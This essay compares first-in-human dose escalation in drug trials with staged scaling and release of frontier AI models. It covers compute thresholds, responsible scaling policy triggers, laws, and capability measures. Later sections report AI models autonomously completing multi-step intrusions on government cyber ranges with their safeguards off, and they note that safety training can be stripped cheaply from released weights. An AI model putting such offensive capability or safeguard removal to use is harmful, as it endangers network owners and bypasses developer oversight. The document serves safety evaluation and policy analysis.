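# Staged AI scaling compared with dose escalation in clinical trials: dose, cohort, observation window and stopping rule

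## Dose escalation in medicine and staged scaling in AI

Researchers use dose escalation to find out how much of a new drug people can safely take. They give a small dose to a few people, watch them for a set time, and raise the dose in planned steps, taking each step only if the people at the previous dose suffered no unacceptable harm. They use this method in phase I, the earliest stage of testing in humans, and especially in first-in-human trials, where nobody has taken the drug before.

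Companies that develop artificial intelligence also advance in steps. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model more capable than its last, tests it, releases it to some people and then to many more. Some developers have promised to hold a model back, or to pause work, if tests show certain dangers. This process resembles a drug trial, but the comparison is hard to make exact. A trial protocol, the document that sets out in advance how a trial will run, specifies the dose, who receives it first, how long doctors watch them and which events halt the trial. The equivalents for an AI model are not obvious.

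### One first-in-human protocol

CC-3 is an experimental antibody against colorectal cancer. It binds CD276, a protein on tumour cells and tumour blood vessels, and CD3, a protein on T cells, so that these immune cells attack the tumour. The main danger of such drugs is cytokine release syndrome, a surge of immune signalling molecules that can kill. In *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial*, Jung, Schlenk and colleagues (2024) describe their plan to give CC-3 to people whose colorectal cancer had spread and who had usually already had at least three courses of drug treatment.

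The starting dose is 50 micrograms, which patients receive as a three-hour infusion once a week for up to 16 weeks. The investigators had no human data on CC-3, so they compared laboratory tests of how it activates T cells with blood measurements from patients who had taken CC-1, a prostate cancer antibody built the same way. They also looked at clinical experience with other antibodies of the same general type. The planned maximum of 4,000 micrograms, 80 times the starting dose, is based on experiments in mice. Repeated doses of 1.4 micrograms had eradicated the animals' tumours, and the investigators estimated the human equivalent at about 4,000 micrograms a week.

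At first, each cohort (the group exposed at one step) is a single patient, who stays in hospital for at least 48 hours after the first infusion. If more information seems necessary, up to two more patients may receive the same dose, with at least 72 hours between one patient's first infusion and the next patient's. The investigators chose 72 hours because they judged it long enough for cytokine release syndrome to appear. In many trials, the first person exposed at a step is called the sentinel. In the ovarian cancer trial described in *A phase 1b, multicentre, dose escalation, safety and pharmacokinetics study of tilvestamab*, one sentinel patient received each new dose, and three more followed if no safety concern arose during an observation period of up to 48 hours. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) makes a single first recipient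 the norm for every cohort, and any exception should have a scientific justification.

A second, longer wait separates one dose from the next. For 21 days, the CC-3 investigators look for dose-limiting toxicity, meaning harm that they agreed in advance would count against raising the dose. An event counts if it occurs within that window, the drug may have caused it, and it reaches grade 3 or worse on the standard scale, where grade 1 is mild and grade 5 is death. The investigators also agreed on a long list of exceptions before they saw any patients. These include grade 3 fatigue that passes within five days and even severe cytokine release syndrome that lasts less than 48 hours.

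After the 21 days, a safety review committee looks at the side effects, the level of the drug in the blood and its biological activity, and sets the dose for the next patient, which can be at most double the previous one. The committee has at least three members, including the coordinating investigator and a representative of the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, so people with a stake in the drug help choose the next dose. A separate board of three independent experts receives reports at fixed points and whenever a dose-limiting toxicity occurs, and can advise changing or ending the trial.

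The single-patient steps end when a patient has an adverse event of grade 2 or worse or a dose-limiting toxicity, when the dose reaches 800 micrograms, or when the committee decides to end them. After that, at least three patients receive each dose, starting with a smaller priming dose and moving to the full dose a week or two later. The trial aims to find the maximum tolerated dose, defined here as a level at which no more than one patient in six has a dose-limiting toxicity. The investigators then treat more patients at that level until 20 have received it.

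The number of patients needed depends on how the escalation goes. If the committee doubles the dose each time and nothing goes wrong, it can reach 4,000 micrograms in eight levels with 19 patients. If it raises the dose by half each time and has to move to larger cohorts at the third level, Jung and colleagues count 13 cohorts and 63 patients. Even the faster escalation takes about half a year, the sum of the observation windows and the priming weeks.

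### The 3+3 rule and the families of trial design

The later part of the CC-3 trial switches to the best-known rule in the field, which Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) state in full in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*. Three people receive a dose. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three receive the next dose up. If one does, three more people receive the same dose, and escalation resumes only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more people at one dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, that dose is too high and escalation stops. The investigators then add people at the next lower dose until six have received it. If at most one of the six has a dose-limiting toxicity, that dose is the maximum tolerated dose.

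The 3+3 rule is popular largely because a doctor can apply it without a statistician. It also follows a principle that the textbook chapter *Coherence in Phase I Clinical Trials* calls coherence, which means that the next patient does not get a higher dose when the latest patient has just had a dose-limiting toxicity. Its weakness is that each decision is based on three to six people.

Designs that follow fixed instructions like these are called rule-based. Model-based designs assume a curve linking dose to the probability of toxicity, which statisticians re-estimate as results arrive. The oldest is the continual reassessment method, from 1990. In model-assisted designs, statisticians do the modelling beforehand and turn it into a table of decisions that clinicians can consult. The most widely used of these is the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. Hinsley (2026), in *Key Considerations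 for Drug Development Pipelines in Early Phase Clinical Trials*, describes rule-based designs as the easiest to run but commonly the worst-performing.

Trial teams have been slow to adopt the designs statisticians recommend. Li and colleagues found the 3+3 rule in about 74% of the cancer trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a later count in which 40% of protocols from 2021 to 2024 used 3+3 and 32% used BOIN. The fall in 3+3 use is probably smaller than it looks, because the later count covered only industry-sponsored trials, while nearly half of the earlier sample was academic.

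The goal of escalation is changing too. The search for the maximum tolerated dose developed with chemotherapy, where doctors could assume that a higher dose meant both more effect and more harm. With newer targeted drugs, a higher dose may add only harm. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration started Project Optimus, which pushes cancer researchers to compare several doses and pick the one with the best balance of benefit and risk. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TrialDesignBench*, consider the change so deep that most past trials can no longer serve as examples of good design. This matters to anyone borrowing from phase I, because cancer researchers have begun to move away from escalating to the highest dose patients can tolerate.

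### Healthy volunteers and cancer patients

Very ill patients received CC-3, but many first-in-human trials recruit healthy volunteers and use the same steps with a far lower tolerance for harm. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for a maximum tolerated dose in healthy people. A volunteer's first dose should normally be below the level at which researchers expect the drug to act, and the highest dose should generally stay within the range in which it acts. At a minimum, dosing stops after one serious adverse reaction, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort.

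*Phase 1 safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamic results of KCL‐286* describes a typical trial, which tested a spinal cord injury drug in healthy men. In each cohort, one man took the drug and one took a placebo first, and the others received their doses up to seven days later.

One meta-analysis of phase I trials outside cancer found three serious adverse events for every 1,000 participants, including some in people on placebo, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Serious adverse events rare in healthy volunteers participating in Phase I trials*. In cancer trials, investigators conventionally accept a probability of dose-limiting toxicity of about 0.3 at the dose they settle on, as *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* explains. The first figure counts serious events over every dose in a trial, while the second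 is a limit for the highest acceptable dose, but the gap between 0.3% and 30% is too wide for this difference in measurement to explain.

The gap exists because the cancer patient may benefit from the treatment. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* attributes the willingness to accept some toxicity to the hope of a better chance of successful treatment, on the assumption that a higher dose works better. "As careful as a clinical trial" can therefore mean two different standards. The healthy-volunteer standard seems to fit a widely released AI model better, because many of the people the model could harm never enrolled in a trial and may not benefit from it.

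The European rules favour delay in both kinds of trial. The European Medicines Agency advises that a sponsor may build in the option of a longer review between cohorts, but must submit a formal amendment to the protocol to shorten the review. Once a dose level has triggered a stopping rule for escalation, the investigators may not simply try that level again.

### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a very large body of text, and often images and other data, through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. This stage has traditionally used most of the computing power. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. To make it a usable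 product, the developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, on human or automated ratings of its answers, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. This second stage, called post-training, has taken a growing share of the computing power, and much of a recent model's skill comes from it.

Developers evaluate the model during these stages and after them. They measure how well it performs ordinary work and test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Red teams, people whose job is to make the model misbehave, look for ways around its safeguards.

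Access then widens in stages. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model to write code and run research, often well before the public hears of it. Restricted access adds selected outsiders, such as security researchers, government testers or a limited set of customers. With general release, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface. In all these stages the weights stay on computers under the developer's control, so the developer can monitor use, block some requests and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights ends that control, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Not all developers follow this sequence. Some never release weights, and others release them on the day they announce the model.

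What a model can do at each stage depends partly on the tools and access it has. An agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. It may run programs, browse the web, send messages or change files, and it acts on the results without waiting for a person to approve every step. If an agent can reach computers outside the laboratory during a test, the test already exposes other people to it, unlike the animal studies that precede a drug trial.

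The last patient in the CC-3 trial receives the same molecule as the first, at a higher dose, whereas a new AI model is a different object from the one before. A developer can also give a trained model to more people and grant it wider permissions without changing its weights. "The next step" can therefore mean either the next model or the next stage of access for the present one, and a plan that covers only one does not limit the other.

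### Earlier comparisons with clinical trials

Earlier proposals to treat AI like medicine have borrowed different parts of medicine for different ends. In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) proposed four phases of testing to find out whether AI tools that defend computer networks work. They had been testing such products for government agencies at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and had found that salesmanship got in the way of technical discussion. In the first phase, experts examine the design and run small tests. In the second, they test the tool on a larger collection of malicious and harmless software in a controlled setting. The third is a large-scale test in conditions close to real operation, and the fourth is monitored deployment, with the possibility of a recall. For a small pilot in a real network, they also suggested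 using decoy computers without the defence as a counterpart to the placebo.

This comparison with the phases of vaccine testing has no equivalent of dose. The tests grow larger and more realistic from phase to phase, but the tool stays the same. Each gate mainly tests whether the product is effective, whereas a phase I trial first tests how much of a product people can tolerate.

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, estimates that drug companies spend 50 to 90% of their research and development costs on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. The drug figure is generous because it includes failed candidates and all clinical trials, and much of that money goes toward finding out whether a drug works. Schons makes a stronger point about independence, noting that drug development has ethics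 committees, safety monitoring boards, outside auditors and public trial registers, and finding no standard equivalent in AI for most of these. Schons also calls for far larger misuse tests, with thousands of attempts to draw out a dangerous ability instead of testing by a handful of experts.

Schons also describes where the comparison fails. Drug trials test for harm to the person who takes the drug and were never designed to detect someone using it as a weapon against others. Deliberate misuse of this kind is one of the main fears about AI. The scale of harm also differs, since the worst outcome that drug developers plan for is roughly the least severe that AI researchers would call a catastrophe.

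The most prominent recent use of the comparison comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argues that for now the best analogy for AI is to cars, aircraft or drugs, products that modern economies depend on and that can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the risks have arrived. His proposed remedy follows aviation more than medicine. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

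Amodei borrows the idea of licensing from these industries. A licensing authority judges a finished product on evidence already gathered, while dose escalation governs how to gather that evidence without hurting too many people. He complains that a drug typically needs seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and suggests that AI could choose doses more accurately so that trials need to test fewer of them. He also accepts that the analogy may stop holding, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

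### The four roles and how to test a candidate

Comparing AI development with dose escalation requires finding AI counterparts to the dose, the cohort, the observation window and the stopping rule. A counterpart qualifies if it serves the same function as the clinical original, whatever a company calls it.

The dose is the quantity that investigators raise. In the CC-3 trial, the committee knows the exact dose before it is given, expects higher doses to carry more risk, and can lower the dose if the last increase was a mistake. In AI, the obvious candidates for the dose are training compute, measured capability, an agent's permissions and the number of users. How well each one fits depends on whether the developer can set it before anyone is exposed, whether risk rises with it in a reasonably orderly way, and whether the developer can lower it again.

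The difficulty with the cohort is the one Schons raises about misuse. A trial patient consents to the risk, receives the drug and suffers its toxicity. Employees and invited testers are the first to use a new model, but if it helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on people outside the group. A small first group therefore serves as a cohort only if its experience reveals the harm that later users or bystanders would otherwise face.

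The length of an observation window should depend on the harm in question, as the 72 hours in the CC-3 trial depend on the speed of cytokine release syndrome. The next step also has to wait until the window ends. Monitoring an AI system for a month while millions of new users arrive is useful surveillance, but it does not protect those users the way a window between cohorts protects the next patient.

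The European Medicines Agency has already set out most of the criteria for judging a stopping rule. It wants the rule to be unambiguous, dosing to stop immediately when the rule is met, and the protocol to state whether the halt is temporary or final. For an AI company's commitment, the main questions are whether an outsider with the rule and the test results could tell that the rule had been met, and whether training or access would then stop without the company having to decide again.

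## Training compute as the dose

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. Of the four candidates for the dose, compute looks the most like a drug dose in milligrams, and companies and governments have based rules on it.

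### What a dose variable has to do

As in the CC-3 trial, a dose has to be measurable and chosen in advance, and risk has to rise with it. The common escalation designs also need doses that investigators can rank from lowest to highest. *Is more better?* (Brock, Homer and colleagues, 2021) examined these last two properties. Combinations of drugs can't always be ranked. If one group takes 10 mg of drug A with 20 mg of drug B, and another takes 20 mg of A with 10 mg of B, nobody can say which group had the higher dose, although a third group taking 20 mg of each has clearly had more than either. Brock and colleagues also fitted curves to results from 115 papers on cancer trials. They found good support, across most kinds of treatment, for the assumption that toxicity rises with dose, but very little for the assumption that benefit does.

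Lawmakers have wanted some of the same properties. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, requires a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the definition will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

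### Counting operations

A developer can choose the amount of raw compute in advance and measure it. A large training run needs chips that the developer has reserved beforehand. The European Commission relies on this in its guidelines when it expects companies to forecast their total compute, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. A developer can also stop a run at a chosen total. It cannot remove compute from a trained model, and returning users to the previous model is about as close as it can come to lowering the dose.

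Training compute is a less reliable measure of dose when comparing models from different years, because it doesn't account for differences in how efficient the training methods are. If researchers find a method that gives the same result with a third of the arithmetic, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method matches a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one.

Training compute also doesn't measure what a model learns. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, gave a system trained only to play chess as an example of a model that obviously poses no catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2023). More compute would presumably make it better at chess. European and Californian rules avoid this problem by covering only general-purpose models, so they use compute to rank models of roughly the same kind.

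### How better algorithms become effective compute

Effective compute is meant to put models from different years on one scale. In 2023 Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training technique. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives a more exact definition, in which effective compute has increased by a factor of K if the new pretrained model performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute.

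To calculate K, researchers first train several models with the old method, using different amounts of compute, and measure each one's performance. A common measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The results give a curve that links compute to loss. The researchers then measure the new model's loss and use the curve to find how much compute the old method would have needed to reach it. They divide that amount by the baseline model's compute to get K.

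In the simplest case, K is the growth in physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A model trained with twice the compute, using a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, has four times the effective compute. This multiplication is valid only if the new method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, which researchers have to check by training models of several sizes.

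Effective compute makes models easier to compare, but the developer doesn't set it directly. Raw compute is like the dose in micrograms that the CC-3 committee chooses. Effective compute is closer to the level of the drug in the blood, because a developer can predict it but has to train the model to measure it. Outsiders would also need the developer's baseline curve to check it.

The result also depends on the choice of tasks. In 2025, Anthropic planned to combine several weighted datasets in areas such as coding and science. A model that has improved mainly at coding will look like a large step if coding has a high weight and a small step if it has a low one. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric.

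### The fourfold trigger

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was closer to a dose-escalation plan than anything the company has adopted since. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

Serious tests take time, so a model could pass a danger level between one test and the next. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to warn early, aiming for a buffer of six times the effective compute between the warning level and the level of real concern. A model that falls just short of the warning level in one test may have almost four times that level's effective compute by the next, which is still within the buffer. The remaining factor of 1.5 let Anthropic continue training while it ran the tests. In the CC-3 trial, by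 contrast, nobody receives the next dose until the 21 days are over.

Anthropic loosened the scheme in October 2024. It lengthened the three-month interval to six months because frequent testing had come at the expense of quality, and it dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. The May 2025 version still required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic measured these improvements by time because it had no metric for them.

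Other developers mostly chose different triggers. METR, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policy of the Korean company Naver was closest to Anthropic's early scheme. Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, and accepts compute as an indicator of performance. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model when that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

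Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so outsiders can no longer calculate when the next test is due.

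### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the company developing it must evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also give that classification to a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

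California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk.

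The compute thresholds in both laws determine which models the rules cover, but they don't limit the size of the next step, so neither law works as an escalation plan. A developer could go from 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundredfold increase, without crossing another compute threshold under either law.

A fixed threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years a developer could match an old 10^25 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. The European Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

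### How large a step should be

Cancer researchers often raise the dose by a modified Fibonacci sequence, in which the ratio between successive doses shrinks. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, give the standard ratios as 2, 1.67, 1.5 and then 1.33 for every later step. This table compares the scheme with constant doubling and the fourfold steps of the early RSP, with the first level set to 1.

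| Level | Modified Fibonacci | Doubling | Fourfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 16 | 256 |
| 6 | 8.9 | 32 | 1,024 |

In 81 trials that claimed to follow the sequence in the table, Penel and Kramar found median ratios close to the standard ones but wide variation between trials, and they recommended dropping the term. Some faster designs double the dose at first. In one of them, investigators switch to 40% increases after one dose-limiting toxicity, or after two patients have moderate side effects that the drug may have caused.

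The argument for shrinking dose steps as the dose rises is that an overshoot matters more near the toxic range. *Guidelines for preclinical and early phase clinical assessment of novel radiosensitisers*, a paper on drugs that make tumours more sensitive to radiation, treats repeated doubling of the dose as risky when patients are having radiotherapy meant to cure them, because a severe reaction could interrupt the radiotherapy and take away the chance of controlling the tumour.

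Compute ratios and dose ratios measure different things, so a fourfold increase in training compute is not necessarily more reckless than a twofold increase in a drug dose. Prediction loss tends to fall by a similar proportion each time developers multiply compute by the same factor, a regularity known as a scaling law. Constant multiples of compute are therefore even steps when measured by loss. But danger may rise less evenly, because a model that usually fails at one stage of an attack may become useful to an attacker once it usually succeeds at that stage.

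Anthropic's earlier policies allowed smaller steps near a danger level. In 2023 the company suggested that it might test after every doubling of compute at higher levels of risk. In 2025 it let the officer in charge of the policy limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in compute if a model was only just below a threshold. The officer could choose whether to set this limit, whereas the proportional dose increases in a Fibonacci scheme shrink on a schedule.

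### A worked example

A footnote in the 2026 RSP still contains a calculation that shows how quickly fourfold steps could follow one another. If compute tripled in a year and algorithms became three times as efficient, effective compute would grow ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic uses these hypothetical figures to explain what it would count as a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

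If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a fourfold step takes 12 × ln 4 / ln G months. That is about 7.6 months for G = 9 and 3.8 months for G = 81. A developer that allowed only doublings, as the CC-3 committee did, would need a new decision about every 3.8 months at the slower rate and every 1.9 months at the faster one.

With a calendar-based reporting schedule, the increase in compute between reports depends on how fast compute grows. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute triples in six months, so a Risk Report at the longest permitted interval would still arrive before a fourfold increase. At 81-fold annual growth, it rises ninefold in six months, which exceeds both the old trigger and the old buffer. Anthropic's separate analyses of individual models could fill the gap if the company judged the new models significantly more capable or risky.

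These figures describe steady progress from one model to the next. Within a single training run, compute can increase fourfold in much less time. If the computers work at a constant rate, the model goes from a quarter of its final compute to the full amount in the last three-quarters of the run. A plan based on compute therefore needs tests during training as well as between models.

### More capability without much more training

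The strongest practical objection to using compute as the dose is that developers can make a model more capable in other ways, most familiarly through post-training. California's total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly addresses the objection, but an operation used there may add more or less capability than one used in pretraining. Better prompts and software around the model may require no further training. METR notes that such changes can improve a model's abilities substantially, and quotes OpenAI's view that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model may do in use.

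Even a small amount of training can greatly change the risk. In 2023 Anthropic judged that someone with a model's weights could almost certainly remove its safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it cannot serve as a limit on risk because some dangerous changes take far less compute.

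A model can do better on a hard task if it has more time to reason or can make more attempts. Both use more inference compute, the arithmetic a model performs while answering, but neither adds to its training compute. A test that allows little inference compute may therefore miss what users achieve with more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists inference compute among the possible triggers for a new evaluation, alongside training compute, user access and the tools available to the model.

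In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger model. The new model gains ability from the stronger model's training with a fraction of the compute. The EU guidelines include the original model's compute in the test for whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This is simple when a company distils its own model, but a company that trains on a competitor's outputs may have no reliable figure to add.

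### The same drug or a new one

Even if a developer counted all of this correctly, a new model could still differ from its predecessor in design, training data and post-training. A deeper objection is therefore that the successor is a new compound and needs its own trial.

The two-drug example from Brock and colleagues shows why total training compute may not be enough to rank models by dose. Two models can have equal totals but different abilities and faults if one had a lot of pretraining and little reinforcement learning and the other had the reverse. A third model with more of both kinds of training is easier to rank above them, but only if the developer used similar data and methods.

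Defenders of compute as the dose can reply that scaling trends make successive models comparable. Developers often train a family of models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size or training compute. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommended giving outside evaluators access to such families so that they could forecast capabilities and risks. It also suggested testing earlier models before a new training run to see how dangerous abilities grow with scale. If those abilities grow smoothly, it makes sense to treat the next model as a higher dose.

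The reply works reasonably well within such a family. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports it less across generations, but that evidence mostly shows what developers chose to do, and few of their documents measure how danger changes from one generation to the next. The company that had relied most openly on effective compute called it an unsettled metric in 2025 and had stopped using it as a trigger by July 2026.

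Anthropic still uses trends in its test for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which compares the current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate over at least three model generations. This comparison makes sense only if those generations can be measured on the same scale, but the scale is overall capability rather than training compute. Anthropic revised the test in April and July 2026, and admitted that it had been hard to turn into a workable rule.

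A successor model therefore seems closest to a new drug from a known family. The CC-3 investigators were testing such a drug. The data on CC-1 helped them make a better guess about where to begin, but they still needed cautious first steps. A developer can likewise use the previous model's record to decide what to test first and how cautiously to start. Compute can indicate when a new round of testing is due, but once the model exists, the developer needs something other than compute to raise in steps.

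## Measured capability as the dose

Two patients can take the same dose of a drug and end up with different amounts in their blood, because one absorbs more of it or clears it more slowly. Doctors take a blood sample when they need to know how much is reaching the body. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a test of what it can do. Capability is a step closer to the harm than training compute is, because a model that can break into a network helps an attacker however much compute was used to train it. But a developer can measure capability only after using that compute.

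A developer can test a model before any outside user has it, whereas a doctor can measure a drug's level in the blood only after someone has taken it. In observations recorded on 23 September, before release, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The time between testing and release can be short. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November.

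### Indices and task lengths

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, become less useful as models approach full marks. A composite index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Researchers treat each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty as unknown numbers and find the values that best fit all the scores, which lets them compare models that took different tests. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither of the two met Epoch's standard for an employee.

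A capability index is good for ranking models but poor for measuring the distance between them. Five points near the top may represent a much larger change in ability than five points lower down. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a rule like the CC-3 trial's, which limits each dose to double the last, would be meaningless if applied to index scores.

Task length has a more natural unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which has this form:

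P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model's success rate is 80% on tasks a quarter as long as h.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But METR had few tasks that long, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

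METR has since added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, even with the new tasks.

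Equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve, so a developer who measures capability in hours cannot use them to plan equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

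Task lengths from benchmarks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap is probably because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas office work depends on background knowledge and on other people.

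### The UK cyber ranges

Developers cannot determine from general measures like these whether a model can do a particular dangerous task, so they and governments also test for that directly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

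AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later came close to completing the attack, according to The Decoder.

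AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

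AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other conditions that made the attack easier than a real one. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the router setup let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These conditions limit what the test can show about real companies, but they probably don't explain the difference between the models, because all of them attacked the same range.

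### How steep the curve can be

In a drug trial, a result like this would mean that nobody had a dose-limiting toxicity at one dose and everybody did at the next. The 3+3 rule would stop the escalation only after the whole cohort had been harmed, so investigators need small dose increases when the curve is this steep.

Some of the steepness may come from how the test is scored. A run on a cyber range counts as a success only if the model reaches the final goal, so small improvements at each step compound. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and one failed step ruins the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step it completes 72% of attempts, and at 99.9% it completes 97%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, but steady progress on individual steps would still look sudden in the overall success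 rate.

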